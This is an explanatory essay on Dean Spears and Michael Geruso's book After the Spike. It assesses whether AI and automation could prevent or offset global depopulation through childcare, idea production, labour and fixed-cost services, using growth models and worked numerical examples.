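# Dean Spears on whether AI and automation offset a shrinking world population

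## The forecast of a shrinking population, and whether AI could prevent it

In July 2025, Dean Spears, an economist and demographer at the University of Texas at Austin, and Michael Geruso, an economist at the same university, published *After the Spike: Population, Progress, and the Case for People*. They argue that the world's population will probably peak within the lifetime of children born today and then shrink with each generation, and that it would be better for it to level off. A common reply is that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will do what the missing people would have done, or will make raising children so easy that the population never shrinks.

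Spears is a professor at the University of Texas, according to the biography on the After the Spike website. He earned his doctorate at Princeton, but the writer James Pethokoukis introduced him as a Princeton professor on the podcast *Faster, Please!*

### A birth rate below two

Spears uses "birth rate" to mean the average number of children that two adults have. At a rate of two, each generation roughly replaces itself. Demographers put the replacement rate at about 2.1 in countries with low mortality, and slightly higher worldwide, because some children die before they can become parents. Spears gave the current world average as 2.3 in *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. The average was around six in 1800, perhaps five and a half in 1900 and five in 1950, though the older figures are rough estimates.

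Spears told Fin Moorhouse on the podcast Hear This Idea, in *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, that annual births had already peaked at about 146 million in 2012. The population is still growing because people live longer and the large generations of recent decades have yet to grow old. United Nations demographers project that the world birth rate will fall to two children per woman in 2064 and that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. In July 2026, the Austrian newspaper Kurier still gave the UN forecast as 10.3 billion in the 2080s, in *Weltbevölkerung*.

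The speed of the decline depends on how far below two the birth rate settles. China's rate is close to one, so a hundred adults have about fifty children, who at the same rate have about twenty-five. At South Korea's rate of about 0.7, a hundred grandparents have about twelve grandchildren. Spears illustrates the world's decline with the US rate of 1.6, which would reduce the population to something like 2 billion over 300 years. He does not predict that the world's rate will fall as low as China's or South Korea's. A rough calculation gives a similar result to his. At 1.6, each generation is four fifths the size of the one before, so after seven generations about a fifth of the peak population of 10.3 billion remains, or a little over 2 billion. At thirty years per generation, that takes about two centuries, on top of the six decades before the peak.

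The birth rate is the uncertain part of the forecast, and Spears relies on how widespread its decline is. Two thirds of people live in countries with birth rates below two children per woman. Latin America's rate is 1.8. India's is also below two, and young women in Uttar Pradesh, one of its poorer states, say they want 1.9 children on average. Africa's rate has fallen from 6.4 in 1950 to about 4.3. Greenberg raised the common objection that a group such as the Amish could keep having large families until its descendants were most of humanity. Spears allows that this is mathematically possible, but it would require the descendants to stay in the group and keep having large families for centuries. The Catholics of Quebec had some of the highest birth rates anywhere in the mid-twentieth century, but their descendants neither stayed in the group nor kept having large families.

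Other researchers expect the peak sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that humanity has probably dropped below replacement already. According to a Chinese news report on their work, 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026), they put the world birth rate at about 2.2 or lower in 2026 and expect the population to peak at 9 billion in 2056. Using data since 1950 from more than 200 countries and territories, they found that the trend was still downward in 219 of them, with no clear sign of long-term levelling off in any. Their date for the peak is almost three decades earlier than the UN's, which gives some idea of how uncertain the timing is.

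### Depopulation or stabilization, at any size

Spears and Geruso compare depopulation, in which the population shrinks generation after generation, with stabilization, in which it levels off. They take no view on the size at which it should level off. Spears told Greenberg that he does not know whether 3 billion people would be better than 6 billion, and that social and environmental science cannot settle the question. But a stable population of any size, even below a billion, requires about two children for every two adults for as long as it lasts. So stabilizing at 3 billion would also require birth rates to come back up eventually, and the later they do, the smaller the stable population will be. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) therefore extended the usual forecasts past 2100, with some scenarios in which fertility stays below replacement and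 others in which it recovers.

Spears argues that population decline will come too late to help the climate, though many people welcome it for that reason. A child born now will be deciding whether to have children around 2055, and countries need to have finished or nearly finished cutting emissions by then. Geruso and Spears (2023) also worry that if the population eventually becomes small, it could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive.

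One claim about AI is that it will stop the population decline by making parenthood easier. A separate claim is that it will make the decline harmless, because machines will supply whatever the missing people would have supplied. Whether the decline would be harmless depends on what a larger population provides. The book gives three reasons to value more people: they have ideas that everyone else can use, their demand makes it worthwhile to provide things that others want too, and their lives are good for them.

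That case comes from the book, but Spears's answers on AI come from interviews he gave in 2025. He discussed the question most fully with Moorhouse and more briefly with Pethokoukis, speaking off the cuff both times and offering no estimates. He and Geruso also say in BCG Henderson Institute's *After the Spike with Dean Spears and Michael Geruso* (2025) that advances in AI and robotics will not replace humans.

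### Childcare robots and the baby button

Moorhouse asked Spears whether birth rates would go up again if education became much cheaper and more automated and robots helped to raise children. "Maybe," Spears said. He would expect more births if having a child were no hassle at all, and he grants that technology could "conceivably" change the private costs and benefits enough to raise birth rates. But he finds it hard to see that happening soon.

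Spears's favourite evidence is the washing machine. Washing clothes used to be very hard work, and parents have since acquired dishwashers, microwaves and infant formula too, but birth rates still fell. A sceptic might, with some reason, give this comparison little weight.

Incomes, schooling and women's working lives changed over the same decades, so nobody can tell what birth rates would have been without the machines. Moorhouse was also asking about automating nearly all chores, whereas a washing machine takes over only one.

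Subsidized childcare is a closer test. Denmark, Sweden and Finland offer it free or cheaply, and their birth rates are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3 children per woman, against 1.6 in the United States. In UT Austin College of Liberal Arts' *Making the Case for People*, a public discussion of the book, Geruso said that organized and subsidized childcare raises births more than any other policy with a measurable effect, but not by much. Childcare is therefore the right place to look for an effect from AI, but extensive subsidies have not brought any of these countries near two. The comparison is imperfect because a robot could also provide care after nurseries close in the evening.

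Spears also uses a thought experiment, the "baby button", to answer questions about artificial wombs. He asks how many times you would press a button that produced a baby with no pregnancy, miscarriage or birth, if you still had to parent the child. Spears's family went through three miscarriages, and he says the button would have spared them a great deal of sadness, but they would still have had the same two children. He doubts that enough people would press it to bring the average number of children back to two.

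This is a good reason not to expect much from artificial wombs. It is a weaker argument against automated childcare, and may even be a reason to think automated childcare would help. If the long years of upbringing are what put people off having children, a machine that took over much of that work would remove the larger burden, which the button leaves in place. Spears's doubt then has to rest on how much of the work parents could hand over. The tasks he listed for Moorhouse range from wiping bottoms to giving the child a smile and a hug on the way to school, and a parent who handed over the hug would lose some of the benefit of having a child along with the work.

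AI could also make life without children more attractive. Economists call what a person gives up to have something its opportunity cost. Spears's example is a child who is sick in bed in the middle of the night. Cleaning up is about as unpleasant as it was a century ago and the cuddle afterwards about as nice, while careers, education and video games have all improved. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, gives a related explanation, that modern life makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. Spears suggested to Moorhouse that AI might bring artificial ways of being happy that "still outcompete having children". AI could therefore raise births by making care cheaper and lower them by improving the alternatives. The concept of opportunity cost doesn't predict which effect would be larger. Spears calls the explanation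 close to tautological, since the main sign that the cost has risen is that people have fewer children.

In 26 countries, the average number of children women have over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9, and it has not returned to two in any of them. Spears prefers the lifetime figure because births in a given year can rise just because people have their children earlier. He told Pethokoukis that there is "no real automatic stabilizer". The 26 cases are strong evidence against the idea that birth rates will recover by themselves or through the policies governments have tried so far. They are weaker evidence about the effect of household robots, which none of those countries had, and Spears says they prove nothing about the future.

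A partial recovery in the birth rate would not stop the decline either. If robots raised a birth rate from 1.6 to 1.8, a large gain by the standard of the policies Geruso describes, each generation would be nine tenths the size of the last instead of four fifths. The population would then halve in between six and seven generations instead of about three. If AI speeds up medicine, longer lives would delay the peak because more generations would be alive at once, but each generation would still be smaller than the last as long as the birth rate stayed under two.

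### The timing objection

Events before 2084 could also make a forecast for that year wrong. Demographers project population by choosing likely paths for births and deaths, based largely on past trends, and computing the consequences. If AI transforms work and home life in the 2030s or 2040s, people will decide how many children to have in an economy for which there are no past data.

In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), the economist Chad Jones described how quickly this could happen. Once someone has built a virtual worker that can do anything a person can do on a computer, he said, running a billion of them only takes more computers. Jones imagines them working a hundred times faster than people and designing better robots, including a hand that can finally grip like a human hand. Moorhouse's childcare would need roughly this kind of robot. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible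 in an empty world?*, likewise writes that if the optimists are right about the pace of AI, the world will soon enter uncharted territory.

Spears conceded to Greenberg that nobody can say what the world's birth rate will be in ten or twenty years, let alone 300. But he is confident that the population will shrink if the rate goes below two and stays there. He told Moorhouse that he was not asking anyone to believe in depopulation "with probability one", only to accept that it is "a likely-enough future to be worth our attention now".

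The objection does not refute that claim. Refuting it would require evidence that AI will raise birth rates in particular, and an economy without precedent could just as easily lower them. The objection is stronger against Spears's bolder statement at the Texas event that no future is more likely than depopulation. That statement depends on the old trend continuing, and a reader who accepts Jones's timetable has less reason to expect that.

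Whether AI could prevent the decline also depends on how soon the population peaks. Spears treats the six decades before the UN's projected peak as time for research, much as scientists and governments have used the six decades since the 1960s to learn about climate change. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that the peak will come in 2056, that leaves half as much time for AI as well as for social scientists.

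## People as sources of ideas, and whether AI replaces them

Even if AI does not stop the population from shrinking, it might contribute what the missing people would have. A large body of economic theory supports Spears and Geruso's argument about ideas, but it is also the argument that AI could most directly undermine.

Spears starts by asking why life is so much better than it was 200 years ago. He told Moorhouse on Hear This Idea that the planet is the same, but people now know how to turn silicon into computer chips and treat infections with antibiotics. He also counts knowing how to teach phonics or run a parliamentary democracy.

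Knowledge is non-rival: one person can use it without leaving less for others. When a sick child swallows an antibiotic pill, nobody else can take that pill, but the formula for making it and the germ theory of disease are still there for the next child. Ten billion people can use the same chemistry formulas as easily as five billion, and they would probably discover new ones sooner. A smaller population makes fewer discoveries, which leaves everyone who could have used the missing ones worse off. Ideas also cross borders, which supports Spears's point to Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that the size of the world's population matters more than any one country's.

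Paul Romer brought this property of ideas into the theory of growth and won a Nobel Prize for it. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Romer studied the increasing returns that come from non-rival knowledge in 1986 and modelled deliberate research in 1990. Chad Jones, the Stanford economist who imagined a billion virtual workers, gave his own example in a talk, *The End of Economic Growth?* (2021). Only one patient can use a given hour of a surgeon's time, but everyone can use the invention of the mRNA vaccine against COVID-19.

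At a UT Austin College of Liberal Arts event, Spears said he doubted that humanity would know as much today if the population had stayed at its 1800 level of a billion. He is probably right, but we can't tell from the history how much of the progress came from the extra people, because knowledge also made the population grow by keeping more children alive.

### Many small discoveries

A sceptic could reply that very few people do research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Spears's interviewer, Moorhouse, put the number of working researchers at roughly ten million, or about one person in 800. A world of 2 billion people could have just as many if one person in 200 did research.

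Spears would answer that most discovery does not happen in laboratories. He told Moorhouse that innovation is "not about rare luminaries" but about processes that many people contribute to. Much of it is learning by doing, in which people get better at a task by doing it and then pass on what they learned. He works with nurses in Uttar Pradesh who care for premature babies without incubators. They use kangaroo mother care, which keeps babies warm and encourages breastfeeding. Doctors and nurses in Colombia developed the method because they had no incubators either. If ordinary work produces much of the world's new knowledge, moving more people into research can't fully make up for a smaller population.

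### Jones's ceiling

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with this equation:

(dA/dt)/A = α S^λ A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, so the left side is its growth rate. S is research effort, the combined work of people and machines to find new ideas. α is a constant for how productive that effort is. λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If it is below one, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones. If β is 3, the same research effort produces an eighth of the earlier growth rate after knowledge has doubled.

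In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the full paper that followed his talk, Jones used this equation to ask what happens when the population shrinks. He replaced S with the number of people, assuming that everyone has ideas while working.

If S stays constant, the equation gives A^β = A₀^β + βαS^λt, where A₀ is today's knowledge and t is time. The right side increases by the same amount every year, so knowledge rises without limit, though its growth rate falls. If S shrinks at a constant percentage rate η, each year adds less than the year before, and the additions sum to a finite total. Knowledge approaches a ceiling of A₀ × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β), where g is knowledge's initial growth rate.

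Jones assumes that the growth rate and the population decline are both 1% a year. With estimates of β between 2 and 3, income per person rises to 60 to 90% above today's level and then stops. He also tries a Romer-style model, in which ideas do not get harder to find. Income per person still stops rising in that model, but at 170% above today's level.

Jones's model gives good support to the way Spears and Geruso set up their comparison. They care more about whether the population levels off than about its size, and in the model a stable population of any size keeps progress going, while one that shrinks forever does not. The model gives less support to urgency. With λ at 1 and β at 3, a stable population would be 59% richer after a century, and one shrinking by 1% a year would be 42% richer. After three centuries, the figures are 115% and 57%. The gap becomes large, but slowly, and even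 the shrinking population is much richer than people are now.

Jones does find one danger in waiting. In a version of the model where society can choose how many children to have, it can change its birth rate too late. In his calibration, once productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to stagnation and a dwindling population. The growth rate in his example is ten times higher, so by this measure, there seems to be time for the decades of research Spears proposes.

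### Substitute or complement

Jones says his results are not a forecast, and he names AI as something that could keep living standards rising while the population falls. Moorhouse asked Spears what would be left of the case for people if AI had largely taken over producing ideas.

Spears replied that AI might be a substitute for human contributions, in which case "we don't need people to have ideas". But it might be a complement that makes people more productive, as the waterwheel, the pencil and the spreadsheet did. Other people would then be more valuable because they could form more teams with machines. If AI is a complement, he told Pethokoukis, it is "all the bigger loss to have fewer people". He told Moorhouse "I don't know" when it came to whether the world is on that path. He claims only that AI could be very good at research without being a substitute for people. His claim is much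 less definite than the statement "will not replace humans" on the BCG Henderson Institute page.

Spears's historical examples do not help much in deciding between the two, because they involve tools, such as the pencil, that needed a user. AI agents can now do long tasks alone, so they may not need one.

Whether AI needs a user also determines what happens to Jones's ceiling. Suppose AI is only a tool, and makes research ten times as productive by raising α. In Jones's examples, that would raise the ceiling from less than twice today's income to between three and five times. There would still be a ceiling, because the number of people using the tool would keep falling. Le Van and colleagues similarly find that more efficient research raises the level of output, but that long-run growth depends on population growth. If machines can do research by themselves, however, S need not fall, and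 a constant S is enough for knowledge to rise without limit. AI could therefore remove the ceiling just by keeping research effort from shrinking, even if it didn't cause an explosion of growth.

### What the loss of people would cost

The formula S = (0.5√H + 0.5√M)² illustrates how human effort, H, and machine effort, M, might combine. It fits Spears's idea of a complement because more machine effort makes each person more productive.

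When H and M are both 1, S is also 1. Halving H reduces S to 0.73, a loss of 0.27 units, or 27%. With H at 1 and machine effort (M) at 100, S is 30.25, and halving H reduces it to 28.66. This loss of 1.59 units is about six times as large, but it is only 5% of the total.

Spears is therefore right that the loss can grow as AI improves. How much the loss matters depends on what we compare it with. He told Pethokoukis that no rate of progress is "good enough" if a faster one is possible, so he would count the whole 1.59 units. Someone who only wants progress to continue would be less concerned, because half as many people, with their machines, do almost 29 times as much research as before. Even with no people, S would be 25 in this formula.

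Other assumptions give very different results. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, a unit of one does the same job as a unit of the other, so losing a given number of people reduces research by the same amount however many machines there are. If they are strict complements, each unit of machine effort is useless without a unit of human effort, so halving the number of people halves research.

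Economists call a less extreme kind of dependence weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat producing goods and ideas as a set of essential tasks, so the scarcest one holds back total output. In slides from Stanford (2026), Jones calculates that an infinite amount of software would make people 2% richer, because software is 2% of the economy. He writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers used in research invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If some tasks always need people, a formula such as S = 1/(0.5/H + 0.5/M) is a better description.

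| How people and machines combine | Formula for S | Loss from halving H when M = 1 | Loss from halving H when M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.5H + 0.5M | 0.25 (25%) | 0.25 (0.5%) |
| The first example | (0.5√H + 0.5√M)² | 0.27 (27%) | 1.59 (5%) |
| Weak links | 1/(0.5/H + 0.5/M) | 0.33 (33%) | 0.99 (50%) |
| Strict complements | the smaller of H and M | 0.5 (50%) | 0.5 (50%) |

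Spears's argument is strongest under weak links, where adding machines increases the loss from having fewer people, both in units and as a share. S cannot exceed twice H, however much machine effort there is. A population that kept shrinking would therefore run into Jones's ceiling again.

But weak links may not last. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can take over one task after another. They find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. In a February 2026 presentation, they also described a scenario in which people keep some tasks permanently and growth slows in the long run. The important question for Spears's argument is therefore whether some essential part of discovery will always need people,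 and the fact that AI makes today's scientists more productive doesn't answer it.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

The kind of theory from which Jones derives his ceiling predicts explosive growth if AI is a good enough substitute for human labour. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, treats this prediction as moderately strong evidence that such growth could happen.

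MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort will probably match that of humans within two decades. They measure AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. They estimate that the efficiency of running AI models improves about tenfold a year and that the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would allow the number of AI researchers of a given ability to grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by 4% at most.

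Their conservative case for the following decade assumes that companies can no longer make their training runs any larger and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvements to its own software. AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year, which is still about ten-million-fold over the decade. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, the same growth equation gives as much progress as more than 300 years at recent rates. A century of progress in a decade would need only about a 600-fold increase in research effort.

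At that pace, the number of human researchers would hardly matter. If half of them disappeared just as AI came to do as much research as humans, AI's fivefold annual growth would replace their work in about three months.

All of this assumes that AI effort can easily replace human effort, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons why it might not. Some experiments have to run one after another, drug trials take time and laboratories need equipment. They answer that AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress elsewhere. But a higher average rate of progress would help little if medicine is one of the slow fields, since many of Spears's examples are medical.

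The result also depends on the form of the equation. In a footnote, they try a version in which additional researchers quickly run out of useful things to do at the same time. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then raises growth to about 20% a year, above the 15% that would count as a tenfold acceleration. That version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear when it is included. Jones's essay accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but suggests only a modest effect on growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

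### How much research AI can do

AI already does some research that people used to do by experiment. Jones and Tonetti give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists have used it to predict more than 200 million structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. AlphaFold replaces people in this step of the work and makes them more productive in the rest. But it does not fully explain why a protein folds as it does, and experiments still reveal details that matter for drugs.

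General-purpose models can take on a wider range of tasks. By 2025, the length of the machine-learning tasks that the best models could generally complete had been doubling about every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that year that if the trend continued, within three to six years models would be able to automate many tasks that take experts up to a month, though they call this extrapolation naive.

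One reason for caution is that the tasks used to measure AI progress differ from much of real research. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the best models of early 2025 matched experts who had up to about four hours. But its tasks are self-contained and well defined, and feedback comes quickly. Working researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

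The answer to Spears's question depends partly on the kind of research. Where a computer can check each attempt quickly, AI can try many approaches and discard the failures. Choosing a research direction requires judging which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. AI is more likely to substitute for people in the first kind of work and to complement them in the second.

Kangaroo mother care is even further from anything a computer can check. Its inventors had to try things with real mothers and babies and see what happened. Spears's argument relies heavily on discoveries like this, and success at predicting proteins or passing RE-Bench is little evidence that AI could make them.

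But the population will not start shrinking until the 2080s, or the 2050s on the earlier forecast. For people's ideas to matter as much then as Spears thinks, machines must still be unable to do some essential part of discovery, and remain so for generations. "I don't know" is still a fair answer to whether they will be, though several decades is a long time for AI to keep improving.

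## People as workers and customers, and what robots can supply

Most work does not produce new ideas. Someone has to bake bread, drive buses and look after old people, and a shrinking population has fewer people to do these jobs. Pethokoukis suggested to Spears that AI and robotics would offset a shortage of workers, and that there might be "plenty of technology and capital" for the workers who remain.

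Spears objected to the word "plenty" because he does not accept that any rate of progress is "good enough". He explained on Hear This Idea that people who ask why the world needs more innovation are probably thinking of another phone app, while babies elsewhere still die because they were born too small or too early. So he would compare a small population with robots to a larger one with the same robots, and count any difference as a loss even if both were richer than people are today.

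That comparison is fair, but it does not show that a smaller workforce leaves each person with less. Half as many people working with half as many machines produce roughly half as much, and they have half as many people to feed. Any loss per person has to come from something that a larger population shares, such as ideas or fixed costs, or from each worker supporting more people.

### Workers and retirees

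On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg raised the complaint that Social Security, the US public pension, is a kind of Ponzi scheme because it relies on a growing number of young people. Spears accepted that ageing will require "economic adjustments". He pointed out that the average age in the United States has risen by nine years over the past 75 years and is projected to rise another seven over the next 75. But he and Geruso say little about pensions in their book, because they think the lost progress matters more.

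A rough calculation supports that choice. If everyone works from 20 to 65 and lives to 85, every 100 workers in a stable population support about 44 young people and 44 retirees. If the birth rate settles at 1.6, they support about 35 young people and 56 retirees. The total rises only from 89 to 91, because having fewer children to support offsets most of the increase in retirees. At a birth rate of one, the total would be 111, a much heavier load. At either of these lower birth rates, the ratio eventually stops changing even though the population keeps shrinking.

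The adjustment could still be difficult, because retirees may cost more than children and governments pay for a larger share of what retirees need. Robots seem best suited to this part of the problem, because they could do some of the work that the missing workers would have done.

### How ageing has affected automation

Employers in ageing countries have already bought more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured ageing as the expected change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone explains about 35% of the variation in how quickly countries adopted industrial robots. When the ratio rises by ten percentage points, a country adds about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about three over the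 period.

Robots might have changed the age mix, rather than the reverse, for example by affecting where workers migrate. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, and their estimates of ageing's effect on robot use became slightly larger. They argue that ageing has this effect because factories rely on younger and middle-aged people for manual work. When those people become scarce, their wages rise and robots become worth buying.

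This is good evidence that some of the missing labour gets replaced without anyone planning it. However, the effect appeared in industry, and an ageing society also needs a lot of care, which is a service. Ageing had no similar effect on the use of computers or manual machine tools. The data also end in 2014, so they don't show how employers will use robots that run on today's AI.

More important for depopulation, they also find that a country's change in population has no relationship with how many robots it adopts, once they account for the age mix. In the calculation above, the age mix stabilizes while the population keeps shrinking. Ageing would therefore encourage automation for a while, but further shrinking would not add to the effect.

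Economists also disagree about how much an ageing population harms economic growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite Robert Gordon's argument that ageing slows growth, but in earlier work they found no negative relationship between ageing and GDP growth. They suggest automation may be the reason.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy in which households choose how much to save and how many children to have, and firms combine workers with ordinary capital and AI. The results come from the model's assumptions, not from data on actual economies. With 10% more AI capital, output rises by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%, so workers' share of income falls by about 1%. Better AI also raises births very slightly, because families are richer. Longer lives reduce births, because people save more for retirement.

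The increase in wages depends on how easily firms can replace workers with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when AI is a closer substitute for workers. Yango sets the elasticity at 2, and more AI would reduce wages if it were above about 3. Yango considers such a high value implausible because published estimates run from about 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates are for capital and labour in general, so they are weak evidence about AI agents that can do long tasks alone.

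The model is also a poor test of what happens when the population shrinks. In its baseline, each household produces two in the next generation, so the number of workers doubles. A larger population has more firms and a greater variety of products, but Yango deliberately cancels out the direct gain from that variety. Spears thinks this gain is one of the main ways other people make us better off.

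### Why other customers are useful

Spears says many people picture the economy as a pie, with every extra person leaving a smaller slice for the rest. He told Pethokoukis to ask why the pie exists. A bakery has fixed costs, such as rent, that the baker must pay however few pies people buy. Nobody will open a bakery for one customer, so anyone who wants a slice benefits from other people wanting one too.

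The same reasoning applies to a bus route, a flight or a well-staffed kindergarten. An episode of Hear This Idea, for example, is almost all fixed cost, because recording it takes the same work whether ten people listen or ten million. When Spears is in India, he uses an expensive electric water filter that serves a single house, and he would rather share the cost of a treatment plant with a whole community. When his mother had a rare cancer, the family had to drive to a bigger city to find a hospital with a specialist.

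Research on medicine supports the argument. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite studies in which drug companies developed more new medicines when demographic change enlarged the market for them. They also cite a study in which policies to increase vaccination led to more clinical trials of new vaccines. Those policies enlarged the market by getting more of the existing population vaccinated, so a market can grow without extra people.

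Many of Spears's examples depend much more on how many people live nearby than on how many live in the world. A bakery or bus route could do well in a world of 2 billion if enough people lived in cities. Greenberg's example on Clearer Thinking was a Manhattan restaurant that sells only rice pudding, and Spears doubted that it could have existed when Manhattan's population was smaller. But Manhattan had more residents in 1910 (about 2.3 million) than in 2020 (1.7 million). The rest of the city has grown, and visitors and higher incomes probably help the restaurant too. The size of the world's population matters most for things that sell worldwide, such as films and treatments for rare diseases.

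On Hear This Idea, Moorhouse suggested that AI might take over the work of a specialist in a rare disease. Spears replied that cheaper supply does not remove the need for demand. Someone is more likely to make sandwiches if two people want them than if only one does. He isn't confident that AI will want the same things as people. That seems right, since an AI system has no use for a sandwich or a cancer treatment. But AI could make it worthwhile to supply products that have fewer customers.

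### A clinic for a rare disease

Moorhouse also gave the example of a disease that affects one person in five million. The dollar figures here are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose a specialist clinic has fixed costs of $10 million a year, and each patient brings in $50,000 more than the cost of treating them. The clinic needs 200 patients a year to break even. If one person in five million needs treatment each year, the world must have 1 billion people for there to be 200 patients.

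The population needed is F / (m × p), where F is the fixed cost, m is what each patient brings in above running costs, and p is the share of people who need treatment. AI could reduce F by doing much of the clinic's work and raise m by making patients richer.

| Clinic's finances | Patients needed | World population needed | Clinics at 10 billion people | Clinics at 2 billion | Clinics at 500 million |
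|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 200 | 1 billion | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed cost falls to $1 million | 20 | 100 million | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Each patient brings in twice as much | 100 | 500 million | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Both changes | 10 | 50 million | 200 | 40 | 10 |

With the original costs, a fall from 10 billion people to 2 billion closes eight of the ten clinics. Patients may have to travel further, but each remaining clinic still has 200 patients. The serious loss comes below 1 billion, when the last clinic closes and the remaining patients have no clinic at all. For a rarer disease, that would happen at a larger population.

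AI can prevent this loss by cutting the fixed cost, without being a customer itself. At a birth rate of 1.6, the population would take about 300 years to fall tenfold, and a tenfold cut in the fixed cost would make up for that. So even quite slow progress in reducing the cost would keep pace with depopulation. But if the population never stopped shrinking, the cost would have to keep falling too.

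Higher incomes are a less reliable solution. If most of the clinic's fixed cost is salaries and all incomes double, doctors will expect to earn twice as much too. The fixed cost then rises to $20 million, and the clinic again needs 200 patients. Higher patient incomes help only if they rise faster than the clinic's costs, so it matters a great deal whether AI can do the work of expensive staff.

Developing a treatment is a much larger fixed cost. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and each patient again brings in $50,000. A population of 10 billion would have 2,000 patients a year, whose treatment would repay the cost in ten years, ignoring interest. With 2 billion people, it would take 50 years, well beyond the usual 20-year patent term. If AI reduced the development cost to $100 million, the smaller population could repay it in five years.

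### What remains of Spears's point

Some of these costs may be hard for AI to reduce. The clinic still needs a building and a scanner, and somebody has to test new treatments on patients. In this example, a world of 2 billion would have 400 new patients with the disease each year. AI could analyse a trial's results quickly, but a trial that needs 500 patients would still take more than a year to fill, even if every new patient joined.

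Spears could also return to his objection to "good enough", since AI that makes clinics cheaper would do so in a large population as well as a small one. With fixed costs of $1 million, 2 billion people could support a clinic for a disease affecting one person in 100 million, while 10 billion could support one for a disease affecting one in 500 million. The larger population would still be better served, but the smaller one would have only 4 to 20 patients a year with any disease in that range. The remaining loss would be terrible for those patients, but much smaller than the loss Spears's argument suggests without AI.

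Some economists worry about demand for a different reason, that automation could leave people unable to buy what machines produce. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas describes an imaginary economy in which machines could produce 10,000 units of fish and coconuts. The machines' owners want only 200 units, and nobody else can pay, so the machines stand idle and full automation reduces output. Imas traces this kind of reasoning to the writers Jaron Lanier and Martin Ford.

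The example supports Spears's claim that cheaper supply does not create customers. But it relies on the strong assumptions that the owners never want anything new and do not share their income. It also has little to do with the number of people, because those who lost their wages still want fish. A government could restore demand by taxing the owners and giving everyone else money.

The same problem could affect the clinic. In Yango's model, AI raises output by more than wages, so a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital. A patient who owns no capital would gain less than average, and might need insurance or public funding to pay for treatment. A smaller population can keep many of the services that Spears worries about losing if patients can pay for them, but without paying patients the clinic might close even in a world of 10 billion people.

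## People as the ones who enjoy life, and whether machines could count

Spears argues that a shrinking world would have fewer good experiences, even if AI had every idea that the missing people would have had, and robots did all their work and kept the clinics open. A good experience needs somebody to have it, so there would be, as he said on Hear This Idea, "fewer hugs, fewer nice cups of coffee, fewer pleasant podcasts". He considers this the most important argument in the book, ahead of the economic ones.

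Making machines more capable is not enough for them to replace people as the ones who enjoy life. A robot can take over a baker's work of making bread for others, but it cannot enjoy the bread on behalf of someone who was never born. AI could replace this part of what people contribute only if it had good experiences of its own.

### Why a richer future raises the stakes

Spears asked Moorhouse to imagine that two more children could live either an average life in the UK or US today or one from 400 years ago. Anyone would choose today. Spears said that if life keeps improving for another few centuries, we should be "all the more excited" about people getting to live then.

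An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it scores 0, and a typical life today scores 10. A stable world of 10 billion people then has 100 billion points of wellbeing, and a world that has shrunk to 2 billion people has 20 billion points, a gap of 80 billion. If AI makes every life three times as good, the totals rise to 300 billion and 60 billion, and the gap grows to 240 billion.

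The smaller population could close the gap only if its lives were five times as good as lives in the larger population with the same technology. Even someone who would enjoy an emptier planet is unlikely to expect that. But the argument assumes that automation makes life better. If automation left people bored and purposeless, the gap would shrink, and if it made most lives worse than not existing, fewer people would be an improvement.

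Spears's example of the two children shows that a better life is preferable for children who will exist anyway. It leaves open the harder question of whether it is better for them to exist than not. The sum relies on the assumption that it is, which philosophers have debated for decades.

### What different views imply

The sum follows the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. On the average view, outcomes are compared by wellbeing per person. On critical-level views, an extra life improves the world only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some threshold. John Broome defends a view of this kind in *Weighing Lives* (2004). Jan Narveson expressed the neutral view in "Moral Problems of Population" (1973), writing that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

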